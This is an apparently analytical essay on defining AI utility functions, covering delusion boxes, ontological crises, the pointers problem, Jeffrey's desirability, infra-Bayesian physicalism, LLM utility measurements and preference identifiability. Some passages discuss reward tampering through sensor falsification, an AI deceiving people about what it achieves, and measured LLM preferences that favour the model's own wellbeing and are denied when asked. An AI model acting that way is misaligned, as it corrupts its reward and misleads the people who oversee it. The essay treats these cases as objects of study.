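Orseau and Ring use the term "delusion box" for a device that lets an agent change its own observations to whatever it likes, and they argue that an agent that maximises a reward in its observations will use one. Suppose working without the box earns an average reward of 0.9 and the box, if it exists, gives a constant 1. If P is the probability that the box exists, trying to use it is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most 0.9 × P + (1 − P). Trying to use the box is therefore worth more once P exceeds about 0.91, and exploration can raise P as close to 1 as the agent needs.

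Hibbard's agent has no such motive. Since r always takes the last value of s, an agent that watches s can repeat what it just saw and be right every time. If it blinds itself, it has to predict s, and its next guess is right with probability 0.99. Errors then accumulate, so after a hundred blind steps a guess based on the true model is right only about 66% of the time, and its accuracy keeps falling towards 50%. The agent would gain nothing by blinding itself, because overwriting a sensor does not change r.

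In his second example, the goal concerns a variable, s, that the agent does observe. s keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random, and the agent scores 1 each time it correctly announces the next value. It can predict three steps in four with certainty and has an even chance on the fourth, so it averages 0.875. If it blinded itself, its average would fall to 0.5. But if the designers had defined the goal on the sensor reading, the agent could score 1 at every step by writing its own announcement onto the sensor. The description protects against this by referring to s, the variable behind the sensor. The agent can distinguish s from the sensor reading because, after a short interference, the sensor returns to the value that s had kept all along.

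The agent also has no reason to replace its goal with an easier one. Hibbard proves that an agent will keep its present utility function if it judges changes to itself by that function and makes only changes that are strict improvements. This holds provided that the environment cannot read or rewrite the agent's program.

He gives two examples but does not prove a general theorem about self-deception. In a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would not value further observation, but it would not gain by falsifying its sensors either. The examples also assume that the designers supply the description directly. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* considers an agent that has to learn its goal from observations. If people send it a large reward to show that something in the world satisfies them, it may conclude that sending the reward satisfied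 them, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

### No match, or too many

Hibbard admits that a description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things, for example if the model has no unobserved variable or has two. The agent then either fails or keeps learning to try to find a match. He expects that designers can avoid this in the physical world by writing sufficiently flexible descriptions. His example is a goal worth 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health.

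His toy world suggests that this may be harder than it sounds. In his models, each variable depends only on the step before. If variables can also depend on earlier steps, a model needs only s. With probability 0.99, s equals the xor of its own values two and three steps earlier, and the second sensor shows the value s had two steps earlier. This model makes the same predictions as the one with three variables, but it contains no unobserved variable, so the description matches nothing. An ideal reasoner would see that r in the three-variable model is the previous value of s, but it still could not tell from the description whether a value it saw one step ago counts as "not observed". Whether a description has a match can therefore depend on how the model is written, even when the predictions are the same.

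A utility function must also assign a number to worlds where the description matches nothing. If all such worlds get the same number, that number affects the agent's choices only when its actions can make such a world more or less likely. An agent that assigns 1 both to worlds with a healthy John Smith and to worlds with no John Smith would be indifferent between his staying healthy and his disappearing.

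If several things match, the agent could give each a weight and average over them, which again requires a common scale. (When the candidates are people who fit equally well, the agent may also need to know its own place in the world.)

### When the terms of the model change

An agent that keeps learning may start to describe the world in new terms, and a goal written in the old terms may then lose its meaning. The 2022 essay that doubts anyone can build a "utility oracle" gives the example of an agent whose task is to fill the reachable universe with paperclips. If its utility function takes the agent's observations as input, the designers have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like. The agent would also lose utility each time it looked away from its paperclips, even to make more, and a new sensor could ruin the function. If the function instead takes the agent's internal picture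 of the world as input, paperclips out of sight still count. But a change in how the agent represents the world can break the function, and the designers would have to understand a future superintelligence's internal representations in advance.

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this kind of change an ontological crisis. His example is an agent that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't contain atoms as clearly defined objects, it can no longer evaluate its goal.

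De Blanc proposes building a map φ from the states of the new model to the states of the old one. If U scores the old states, then U(φ(x)) scores a new state x. The map can be uncertain, in which case φ(x) is a probability distribution over old states, and the score of x is the average of their scores, weighted by probability.

To find φ, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models agree as closely as possible. If a state of the new model is translated into the old one, the old model predicts what some action would lead to, and that prediction is translated back, the result should be close to the new model's own prediction. The same should hold in reverse. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings. He measures the disagreements by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), adds them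 up, and looks for the maps with the smallest total.

He tries this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between, and its goal is to be at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. A search program, run ten times from random starting points, found several local optima. The best one matches each end to the same end as before, and the middle place to the old second and third places with a probability of about one half each. The translated goal gives 1 to the right end and 0 to the other places, which is what most people would expect.

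This goal carries over easily because the agent can see the end of the corridor. If the goal had been to stand in the second place from the left, the same map would give 1 to the new second place and about 0.5 to the middle one. The arithmetic produces this result, but it is hard to see why a person who wanted the second place would half want the middle. Using the best-fitting map therefore settles a question about value that the original goal left open.

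De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and the computation is intractable for large ones. A logically omniscient agent could do the computation anyway, but it would still be unclear whether the best map is the right one. De Blanc also suggests that programmers could translate the goal into every model in a large family before they switch the agent on. The agent would have a complete utility function from the start, and no later discovery within the family would cause a crisis.

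A reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* develops a similar idea by reversing the order. The designers first fix one coarse model in which the goal makes sense and which leaves most of the laws of the world open. They then have the AI give credence only to detailed hypotheses that come with a map into the coarse model. For Ana's AI, the coarse model might contain people, plots and buildings but no physics, and each detailed hypothesis would specify which arrangements of matter count as a garden. The utility of a detailed state is the utility of the coarse state it maps to, so the function covers every hypothesis before the AI has learned anything. However, an AI built this way can never come to believe a hypothesis in which nothing counts as a person. That seems harmless for people and gardens, but some human concepts turn out to refer to nothing real, and an AI whose coarse model included one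 of them could not discover this.

### Concepts that only people have

Human values raise a further difficulty because the goal belongs to a person and the world model belongs to the AI. A latent variable is a quantity in a model that is inferred rather than directly observed. Wentworth argues that people mostly value latent variables in their own models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, and care little about the light that reaches their eyes. He defines the pointers problem as finding what in the world, or in another agent's model, corresponds to these variables, and what "corresponds" means.

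An AI that adopts the human model of the world will predict badly wherever that model is wrong. If it uses its own better model, that model may not include the things people value. Wentworth sees some reason for optimism about concepts like "tree". Trees recur all over the Earth, and examining one gives information about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could recognise the pattern. Other concepts, such as ghosts and perpetual motion machines, probably correspond to nothing in the world.

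Letting people rank the AI's actions directly does not avoid the problem. People would have to predict the results using their own models of the world, and some actions may not fit into those models at all, just as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model.

The mismatch may well grow as AI improves. Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), contrasts a self-driving car of its day with a future AI that learns a model of a whole society by talking to billions of people. Engineers designed most of the car's model of streets and traffic lights, and a passenger's own model easily contained it. No human could design or understand the future AI's model, so engineers could not build detailed safeguards into it as they did with the car.

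Abram Demski replied in 2021 with an essay that shares the title *The Pointers Problem*. His example is depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition that causes various symptoms, though many psychologists think it is a set of phenomena that reinforce each other. Suppose people could think of it only as a single condition, and an AI's model contained all the linked phenomena but nothing called "depression". The AI's detailed knowledge ought to make it better at helping. But it would be wrong for the AI to aim at convincing people that depression was gone, and falling back on the human model would waste what it knows.

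Demski considers translation between the two models close to the answer, but there may be no good translation, and an AI should then fail gracefully instead of acting on the best of the bad ones. His alternative starts from the person who wants help. Suppose a psychiatrist trained in philosophy has won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression that has also led to better treatments. You might trust their judgement of how depressed someone is more than your own, even though you can't follow the theory. In the same way, people can believe that an AI's estimates track what they care about without sharing its model. Demski proposes that the AI pursue human values using models that, by people's own standards, track those things well. It should aim for estimates that correlate with the truth as people conceive of it, because an AI that aimed for correlation with people's opinions could succeed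 by deceiving them.

He also gives a harder version of the ghost example, in which learning that ghosts don't exist could matter even though there are no ghosts to be unhappy. People in a society might justify honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives by the need to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep these values without the explanation, drop them, or keep only those they would have come to hold anyway. If their beliefs already determine how they would react, an AI that knows those beliefs can work out the reaction. The hard case is when they would not trust their first reaction and would want to think carefully about how to respond.

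On this account, the right match between human concepts and the AI's model depends on what people would accept as a better way of tracking the things they care about. An ideal reasoner that knew this could derive the match, except where people's standards conflict or don't cover the case.

Demski makes a related suggestion, that an AI should adopt the user's prior as well as the user's utility function. The reviewer of *The Pointers Problem* asks how such an AI could do better than a user who already acts almost optimally on that prior. The reviewer answers that the AI can observe and act in different ways, including by using a programmable computer directly. If the AI were logically omniscient, only the additional observations and actions would give it an advantage.

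### Describing a process instead of its result

In his later book, Hibbard still defines utility functions on learned models but no longer tries to describe human values by rules. He argues that people cannot state their values well enough, so an AI has to learn them statistically. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, arguing that organisms judge good and bad using many selectors, which evolved at different times, work at different levels and respond to different contexts. Most of this process is implicit, and the paper concludes that no single utility function could capture it.

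The first half of this argument is a good reason not to write a list of valuable things into an AI, but the conclusion needs more support. A value that depends on context can still be a function of worlds, since a complete world includes the context, and a function can exist even if no one can write it down. The conclusion would follow if the selectors conflicted and nothing about the organism settled the conflict.

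Another response to the difficulty of listing values is to describe a process that would produce them. Demski calls such a description a compressed pointer. An AI can have the goal of cooperating with people while knowing very little about them, and that goal may be much simpler than human values. In 2012 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a detailed version called indirect normativity. It starts with a mathematical specification of a person's brain, based on recordings of it. In the hypothetical process, that person would be in a simulated environment with an extremely powerful computer and could think for as long as they liked about what the AI should value. The AI's utility function is whatever function the person would finally write down. This definition has a meaning even if nobody runs the process.

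Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to humanity. In Demski's summary, it defines people's values as what they would think if they were somewhat smarter and better informed and had grown up together for longer. Both definitions go beyond Hibbard's descriptions of objects because they describe a calculation whose result is the goal.

Let x be the inputs, such as a full description of a brain and its simulated surroundings, and let F be the process, so that the utility function is F(x). A logically omniscient AI that knows x also knows F(x). But an ordinary computer might have a perfect description of Ana's brain and still be logically uncertain about what she would conclude after a year of thought.

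The AI can lack only the inputs. Suppose its evidence leaves two possible descriptions of Ana's brain, with credences 0.6 and 0.4, and reflection would lead the first to the garden and the second to the workshop. The AI then faces the same table as before and has the same reason to ask her. But if the process of reflection never ended, or ended without a verdict, the goal would have a gap that no input could fill.

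Finding the inputs is also a matching problem, though perhaps a smaller one, because the AI has to find Ana in its model rather than "beauty" or "happiness". Recordings of her brain help only if the AI interprets them correctly. A program that reproduces the recordings might be a model of her brain, or a model of the scanner that includes only as much of her brain as the scanner picked up. In the second case, the AI would work out, without error, the conclusions of a mind that is not hers.

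## The view that preferences attach to propositions and not to whole worlds

Averaging over candidate functions and matching a description to a learned model both assign a number to every complete world. Demski denies that an agent needs these numbers. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, he still uses probabilities, values and averages, but assigns them to propositions such as "Ana has a garden", which leave most of the world undescribed.

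### Two objections to scoring whole worlds

Demski argues against a view he calls "reductive utility". On this view, a utility function gives each physical configuration of the universe a number, and a computer program must be able to calculate this number to any desired precision from a description of the world. He admits that this may be a straw man, since he has only heard people defend the full view in conversation, but he expects that many researchers assume a good part of it.

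One of Demski's objections is that an agent should not have to define what it cares about in terms of quarks, since people had preferences long before anyone had heard of quarks, and nobody knows the final physics. He starts from the agent, whose beliefs are about whatever it can think about. It infers both chairs and quarks from its experience, so neither is more truly the subject of its preferences than the other. The agent may also never describe anything completely, because there might always be more detail to add.

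His other objection is that a preference can be easy to understand even though its utility function is uncomputable. For example, an agent might get 10 units of utility if it ever pushes a certain button and −10 if it never does. We can write a world as an endless row of digits, with a 1 for each day the agent pushes the button and a 0 for every other day. A program can search the row and return 10 when it finds a 1, but if the row contains only zeros, it searches forever and never returns −10. No other program can compute the function either, because a program that stops has read only finitely many digits, and if those are all zeros, a 1 could still come later.

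An agent that works with propositions never has to evaluate the whole row. It only needs a probability that it will push the button. Suppose it initially assigns probability 1/2 to never pushing it, 1/4 to pushing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. Its expected utility is easy to compute and starts at 0. If it doesn't push the button, the probability that it ever will falls to 1/3 after one day, 1/5 after two and 1/9 after three, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3, −6 and −7.8. Pushing the button at once is worth 10, so the agent does that.

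Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who reviewed Demski's essay, doubts that this works in general. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and a machine pushes the button on day n if the program halts after n steps. A computer can work out how probable any finite run of days is. But the probability that the machine ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program eventually halts. This number is called Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it. Expectations about propositions can therefore be uncomputable, just as the utilities of worlds can.

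### Probability and desirability

Demski takes his alternative from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who presented it in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and the mathematician Ethan Bolker. The agent has a stock of propositions, which it can combine with "and", "or" and "not". Every proposition it considers possible has a probability and a desirability, which measures how welcome the news would be that the proposition is true. If A and B exclude each other, then

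D(A or B) = [P(A) × D(A) + P(B) × D(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)]

Suppose A has probability 0.3 and desirability 10, and B has probability 0.1 and desirability 2. The desirability of "A or B" is (0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 2) / 0.4 = 8. It is closer to 10 than to 2 because A is three times as probable as B. If the two probabilities changed places, the desirability of "A or B" would fall to 4, even though the agent likes A and B as much as before.

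Acts are propositions too. "The AI builds the garden" covers two cases: Ana wants the garden, which has desirability 1, or she wants the workshop, which has desirability 0. If building the garden is no evidence about what she wants, these cases have weights 0.6 and 0.4, so the act has desirability 0.6, the same as its expected utility under U*. The AI can calculate this without describing the rest of the world.

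The AI can add detail later. Suppose it starts to consider roses and splits "Ana wants the garden and gets it" into a case with roses, with a quarter of the proposition's probability and desirability 1.3, and a case without them, with the remaining probability and desirability 0.9. The weighted average is still 0.25 × 1.3 + 0.75 × 0.9 = 1. The AI can keep splitting propositions as long as the weighted average of the parts' values equals the value of the whole. Jeffrey's agent starts with values for propositions and only has to keep them consistent with one another, whereas an agent on the world-based view derives them from the worlds in which the propositions are true.

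*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* compares Jeffrey's framework with Savage's. In Savage's theory, states describe matters outside the agent's control, and an act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. The agent has to rank every such function, including one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't, even if it thinks this is impossible. It also assigns no probabilities to its own acts. Jeffrey's agent can ignore whatever it considers impossible, and it can give "I will build the garden" a probability like any other proposition. A commenter replies that Savage's framework can also represent an agent's beliefs about itself if one stretches the definitions of "state" and "act".

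The preference-fixing facts are easy to include, since "Ana wants the garden" is one more proposition. A claim such as "gardens are valuable in themselves" could presumably be one too, even if no physical fact settles it. Reductive utility cannot include such a claim. But the standard version of Jeffrey's theory still assumes that an agent can compare any two propositions it considers possible.

### Two people with the same preferences

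An agent's preferences determine its probabilities uniquely in Savage's theory, but usually not in Jeffrey's. Suppose that Mia and Noah have the following probabilities and desirabilities, where "neither" means that both A and B are false, and a proposition certain to be true has desirability 0.

| Proposition | Mia: probability | Mia: desirability | Noah: probability | Noah: desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
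| A | 0.30 | 10 | 0.45 | 6.67 |
| A or B | 0.40 | 8 | 0.56 | 5.71 |
| B | 0.10 | 2 | 0.11 | 1.82 |
| Not B | 0.90 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.22 |
| Not A | 0.70 | −4.29 | 0.55 | −5.45 |
| Neither | 0.60 | −5.33 | 0.44 | −7.27 |

Mia and Noah rank all six propositions in the same order, and both satisfy the averaging formula. The ranking doesn't determine whether someone gives A a probability of 0.30 or 0.45.

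Noah's probability for each proposition is Mia's multiplied by 1 + 0.05 × D, where D is her desirability for that proposition, and his desirability is D divided by the same factor. The product of probability and desirability stays the same, so the averages still work. The factor has to be positive for every proposition, which limits how far Noah's numbers can differ from Mia's. Assuming that desirabilities have no upper or lower bound makes the probabilities unique again, because any such change would then give some proposition a negative probability. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* mentions a second remedy in its comments, which is to add the agent's direct judgements about which of two propositions is more probable.

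*The Representation of Beliefs and Desires Within Decision Theory* (1997) interprets the lack of uniqueness as a formal version of the familiar problem that people's behaviour does not fully determine what they believe and want. This matters for an AI that tries to learn Ana's wishes from her choices, because it could mistake a belief for a wish. It matters less when the AI makes its own choices, since it can have definite probabilities whether or not an observer could recover them.

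### What unlimited reasoning changes

The objection from computability does not apply to a logically omniscient agent. Such an agent knows whether an endless row of digits contains a 1, because the answer follows from a complete description of the row. It also knows Chaitin's constant, which follows from the definition of the programs involved.

Demski's preferred version of his view is also a theory of limited reasoners. It replaces the utility function with expectations that an agent revises by logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before proving or refuting them. If delay brings some benefit, such an agent could put off pushing the button forever while always expecting to push it eventually, and Demski notes that its beliefs would be coherent throughout. A logically omniscient agent that knew its own program and its surroundings would know whether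 it would ever push the button.

Kosoy also objects that utility functions like the one for the button may leave no best plan. Suppose that pushing the button on day n is worth 10 − 1/n and never pushing it is worth −10. Pushing it a day later is always slightly better, but never pushing it is worst of all. Unlimited reasoning does not help, because there is no best day. Demski would accept a plan whose shortfall has a known limit, whereas Kosoy finds such utility functions strange and poorly motivated.

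Demski later explained that he had built computability into the view he attacked to make several points at once, and that this had "set up a false dichotomy". One can drop the computability requirement and still assign utilities to whole worlds.

The objection about what the function covers is harder to dismiss. Logical omniscience does not supply new concepts, so an AI without the concept of a quark cannot deduce it from beliefs about gardens. If a new concept can always split what seemed to be one complete world into several, a function defined on those worlds will need extending, however well the AI reasons.

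The objection is weaker if the AI's concepts already cover everything that matters, because the AI could then treat its most detailed propositions as worlds. The button example also suggests that the two approaches may not differ much, since the values of ever more detailed propositions approach the value of a complete world. As more days pass without a push, the agent's expected utility approaches −10, the utility of the world in which it never pushes the button.

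Even where the objection succeeds, the AI can still choose by Jeffrey's original rule, which is to make true the act-proposition with the highest desirability. Desirability is itself an expected value.

### Physics as a finer model of a coarse world

Kosoy agrees with Demski that an agent should not need to know microscopic physics to have preferences. But she would keep the utility function and define it on a coarser description of the world, as in the proposal to fix a coarse model first. Physics would then be a more detailed account of how that coarse world changes. Biology and chemistry would help Ana's AI predict how a bare plot becomes a garden, but the scores would depend only on the state of the plot.

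Demski doubts that human values fit any single coarse description. Someone might think about a decision as an economist one day and as a hippie the next, and recognise different things in the world each time. Reconciling the two views would take philosophical work rather than averaging, and that work might never be finished. Kosoy replies that this confuses the preferences of an ideal agent with those of people, who are only partly coherent. She thinks people's preferences change over time, and that an AI should learn how they change instead of relying on a theory of rationality to determine how they ought to.

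Kosoy's answer is persuasive for an AI that already has a definite goal. But if the AI has to serve Ana while she is still deciding how to think about her garden, it will need a rule for choosing among the conclusions she might reach, and her utility function over a coarse world does not supply one.

### Valuing what the universe computes

In her review, Kosoy also claims that a theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism solves the ontology problem without giving up utility functions. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel consider defining values through a map from physical states to the things an agent cares about, but they think such a map makes absurd hypotheses too simple.

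Kosoy illustrates a related problem in *14* (2022), an interview on Filan's podcast about AI alignment. Someone throws a towel over an AI's camera, so that every pixel goes black. An AI that describes the world in terms of its own observations may take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever this happens, because "all pixels are black" is a very short description. In terms of physics, the same event is complicated to describe and the idea is absurd. Kosoy and Appel argue that a map from physics to paperclips has a similar effect, because it makes it easy to state a hypothesis in which a constant of nature doubles when all paperclips are red.

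Kosoy and Appel's alternative is to attach value to computations. Suppose an agent wants diamonds. Its designers choose a theory of physics in which they can define "diamond", perhaps a simple theory of atoms, and write a program that calculates how such a world develops. The agent then tries to determine whether the real universe, whatever it consists of, carries out that calculation. If it does, the diamonds in the calculation count. The agent can therefore move from a theory of particles to a theory of fields without redefining its goal. Kosoy and Appel suggest that human values might work the same way, with a "theory of people" implicit in our brains replacing the theory of atoms.

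*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* explains what it means for the universe to carry out a calculation, using 7 × 9 as an example. It starts by treating the answer as open. If everything in the universe could have happened the same way whether the answer was 42 or 63, the universe has not computed it. If someone arranges objects in seven rows of nine and counts them, those events are compatible only with 63, so the universe has computed the answer.

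The agent has to leave some questions open without assigning probabilities to the answers, so each of its hypotheses is a set of probability distributions. It chooses the act with the highest worst-case expected utility over the set. If the probability that Ana wants the garden could be anything from 0.5 to 0.7, building the garden has an expected utility of at least 0.5 and building the workshop at least 0.3, so of the two the agent chooses the garden.

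In the interview with Filan, Kosoy defends the use of sets with an example about a sequence of zeros and ones. The digits in even positions follow a rule that the agent has considered, but the digits in odd positions follow no pattern it has thought of. An ordinary Bayesian agent might treat the odd digits as fair coin flips. If they aren't, this mistake can prevent it from learning the rule for the even digits. An agent that makes no assumption about the odd digits can still rely on what it knows about the even ones.

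The theory fits awkwardly with logical omniscience. If an agent already knows that 7 × 9 = 63, every possible history of the universe is compatible only with that answer, so every history seems to contain the calculation. An ideal reasoner would have to set aside its knowledge of mathematics to ask what the universe computes.

A more serious problem is the original theory's monotonicity principle, which says that carrying out more computations in the universe can never make an outcome worse. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is therefore the worst possible outcome, and more copies of itself never make things worse. An agent that cares about other people must treat the destruction of everything that matters as at least as bad as any amount of suffering. Many people disagree, since they can imagine worlds worse than nothing. In a later comment on *Infra-Bayesian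 physicalism*, Kosoy calls this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory, and says that every solution she knows "requires biting a strange philosophical bullet".

Kosoy and Appel expect the practical harm to be limited. An AI that followed the principle would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but by then things would already have gone terribly wrong. They add that they may have overlooked other failures.

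*Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* removes the requirement with new definitions. The first step is to keep only the possibilities in which the universe carries out as few computations as the hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar step and expected it to interfere with learning, because an agent's conclusions would stop being consistent when the agent moved to a finer description of the world.

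Kosoy and Appel also leave for future work the case of an agent that is uncertain about its own utility function. Ana's AI is in that position unless its designers can combine the candidate functions into one beforehand. The theory therefore gives a possible answer to what a utility function should be about, but not a way for the AI to work out which function is right.

### Language models and short descriptions

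Researchers can also look for utilities in the choices of existing AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) did this with 23 language models, 18 of them open-source, and 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They presented two descriptions at a time as observations about the world, asked the model which "implied state of the world" it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then calculated how often the model chose each outcome.

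They modelled the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The predicted probability that a model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)]

where Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84% of the time. The researchers fitted the curves to some of the choices and tested them on others. The predictions were more accurate for larger models.

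Larger models were also less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. The rate fell below 1% for the largest models, whereas random choices would make a quarter of all groups of three circular. Larger models also gave lotteries utilities closer to the average utility of their prizes.

This held even when the question did not state the odds. For example, the utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" was close to the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning, weighted by how likely each was to win. Jeffrey's formula requires this average because the general proposition is true if one of several mutually exclusive propositions is true.

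Mazeika and colleagues also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities predict more than answers to forced choices, though they failed to predict many of the open-ended answers.

The researchers also estimated exchange rates between lives and other goods by fitting a curve of the form U(N) = a × ln N + b to the utilities of different quantities N of each good. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the same model may deny such preferences when asked about them directly.

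These ratios depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If two goods have the same a, their exchange rate is e raised to the difference in b divided by a. A difference in b of 2.3 × a gives a ratio of ten, and doubling that difference gives a hundred. A moderate error in the fitted utilities can therefore produce a large error in the number of lives.

The way the researchers combined answers also limits what the results show. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome half the time and look indifferent between all of them, even though it was only picking the first option. The models could also answer only "A" or "B", so they could not report having no preference.

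The descriptions are propositions, not complete worlds. "You receive a pet parrot" does not specify who gives you the parrot, whether you can look after it, or what else is happening. A model's preference for this outcome may depend on assumptions about all these things. In Jeffrey's terms, the fitted number is a desirability, an average over the ways the description could be true, so it depends on the model's probabilities as well as its values. If GPT-4o associates an outcome with other good or bad events, the experiment may count a belief about those events as part of the outcome's value.

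Any complete and consistent ranking of 500 descriptions has a utility function, because one can number them from worst to best. The finding that large models come close to such a ranking and the finding about lotteries are both informative, but neither shows that the models have utilities for complete worlds, or that they would keep the same ranking if the descriptions included more detail. A model with coherent preferences of this kind could also still fail to do what a person wants, such as by building a workshop for someone who wanted a garden.

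## The view that missing data leave preferences partly undefined

An AI that averages over candidate functions, matches a description to its model or assigns desirabilities to propositions gets a number for each action it could take. On the remaining view, the facts do not always determine such numbers. Even an AI that knew everything about Ana might find that neither the garden nor the workshop is better for her, and that the two are not equally good.

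### Opposite goals behind the same choices

To infer people's goals from their behaviour, an observer needs to know how well they pursue those goals. A chess player who loses her queen may have blundered, or she may be letting a child win. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair (p, R). R is a reward function, which scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The planner p turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out R.

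Suppose Ana spends every free Saturday in a neighbour's workshop and never visits the public garden next door. At least three accounts fit:

| Account of Ana | Reward for workshop | Reward for garden | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes workshops | 1 | −1 | She takes the option with the highest reward |
| She likes gardens | −1 | 1 | She takes the option with the lowest reward |
| She cares about neither | 0 | 0 | She goes to the workshop whatever the rewards are |

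Armstrong and Mindermann prove that, for any reward function and any behaviour, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce the same behaviour, as in the last row. Watching the person for longer does not help identify the reward function, since they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

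If an AI acting on this evidence builds the workshop and Ana likes gardens, it gets −1 when it could have had 1, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other policy guarantees a smaller one. Everitt and colleagues proved more generally that, whatever an agent does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this theorem to their problem.

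Preferring simple explanations is a natural remedy that does little to settle what Ana likes. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function turns any pair into its opposite and adds only a few bits to the program. So the account on which Ana competently seeks what she likes is about as simple as the one on which she competently avoids it.

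Some absurd accounts are probably simpler than the sensible one. One such account is that Ana is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. Writing this down takes little more than a description of her behaviour. A sensible account also has to separate her wishes from her mistakes, which takes a lot of information. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people really wanted would have to include the size of the effect for each product. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are close to the simplest possible ones in any "reasonable" programming language. They conjecture that the sensible account is more complex, and give qualitative arguments for this.

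People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody learns these from observation alone. Designers could build such assumptions into an AI. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests assuming resource rationality, meaning that people make good use of limited time and computing power. This would count against the hypothesis that Ana carefully picks what she likes least, and would give more weight to decisions she made after longer thought. Armstrong and Mindermann are less hopeful, because they think the idea would be extremely difficult to apply and wrongly treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

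The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it does not show that Ana has no definite goal. An AI might also know what goes on in her brain and what assumptions she and her neighbours use to interpret one another. The case for a real gap in her preferences depends on whether those assumptions are definite enough to determine her goal. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such assumptions vary. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions in a survey can change what people report about their own values. If several sets of assumptions are equally acceptable and imply different goals for Ana, an AI could not choose between them by observing more.

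Armstrong went further in an online discussion of his work. He suggested that "fuzziness" might be a better word than "uncertainty", because complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains would not remove what he was describing. On his account, an AI that learns to separate acceptable worlds from unacceptable ones would construct a boundary that people cannot know, rather than discover one they already had in mind. Image classifiers do much the same when they separate cats from dogs.

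If Armstrong is right, the rule from facts to preferences does not return a single utility function, even when the AI knows all the facts and can reason without limit. The derivation of U* required the facts to yield one function, or at least definite weights for several, and in this case they yield neither.

### Values that resist a trade-off

Conflicts between values may leave gaps of this kind. *Beyond Preferences* describes someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to rank these options, even though she knows what each would be like. *Beyond Preferences* calls this a preferential gap and cites experiments as evidence that people have them. It concludes that a utility function can at best approximate human preferences.

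In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) draws a similar conclusion from population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. One theorem, due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, starts with a population of very happy people. Making them happier still and adding many people whose lives are barely worth living does not seem to make things worse. If enough people are added, giving everyone the same very low level of welfare seems at least as good as the unequal distribution. Raising everyone slightly above that level is clearly better. But the original population also seems at least as good as any population whose members have lives barely worth living. These judgements form a circle, so no complete ranking can satisfy them all.

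Eckersley instead proposes a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. He proves that at least two comparisons in the circle must be uncertain to break it. If only one were uncertain, the comparisons around the rest of the circle would still link its two outcomes and determine how they rank.

The theorem does not show that there is no right answer, since one of the judgements may be false. Eckersley replies that it would be irresponsible to build a contested answer into an AI while people are so uncertain and divided. This is a good reason for caution, but there may still be a right answer that nobody has found. His other proposal, to give probabilities to rival rankings (70% that A is better and 30% that B is), is closer to averaging. His arguments therefore make a clearer case for an AI that represents doubt about its goals than for the claim that preferences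 are undefined.

### Letting a set of functions decide

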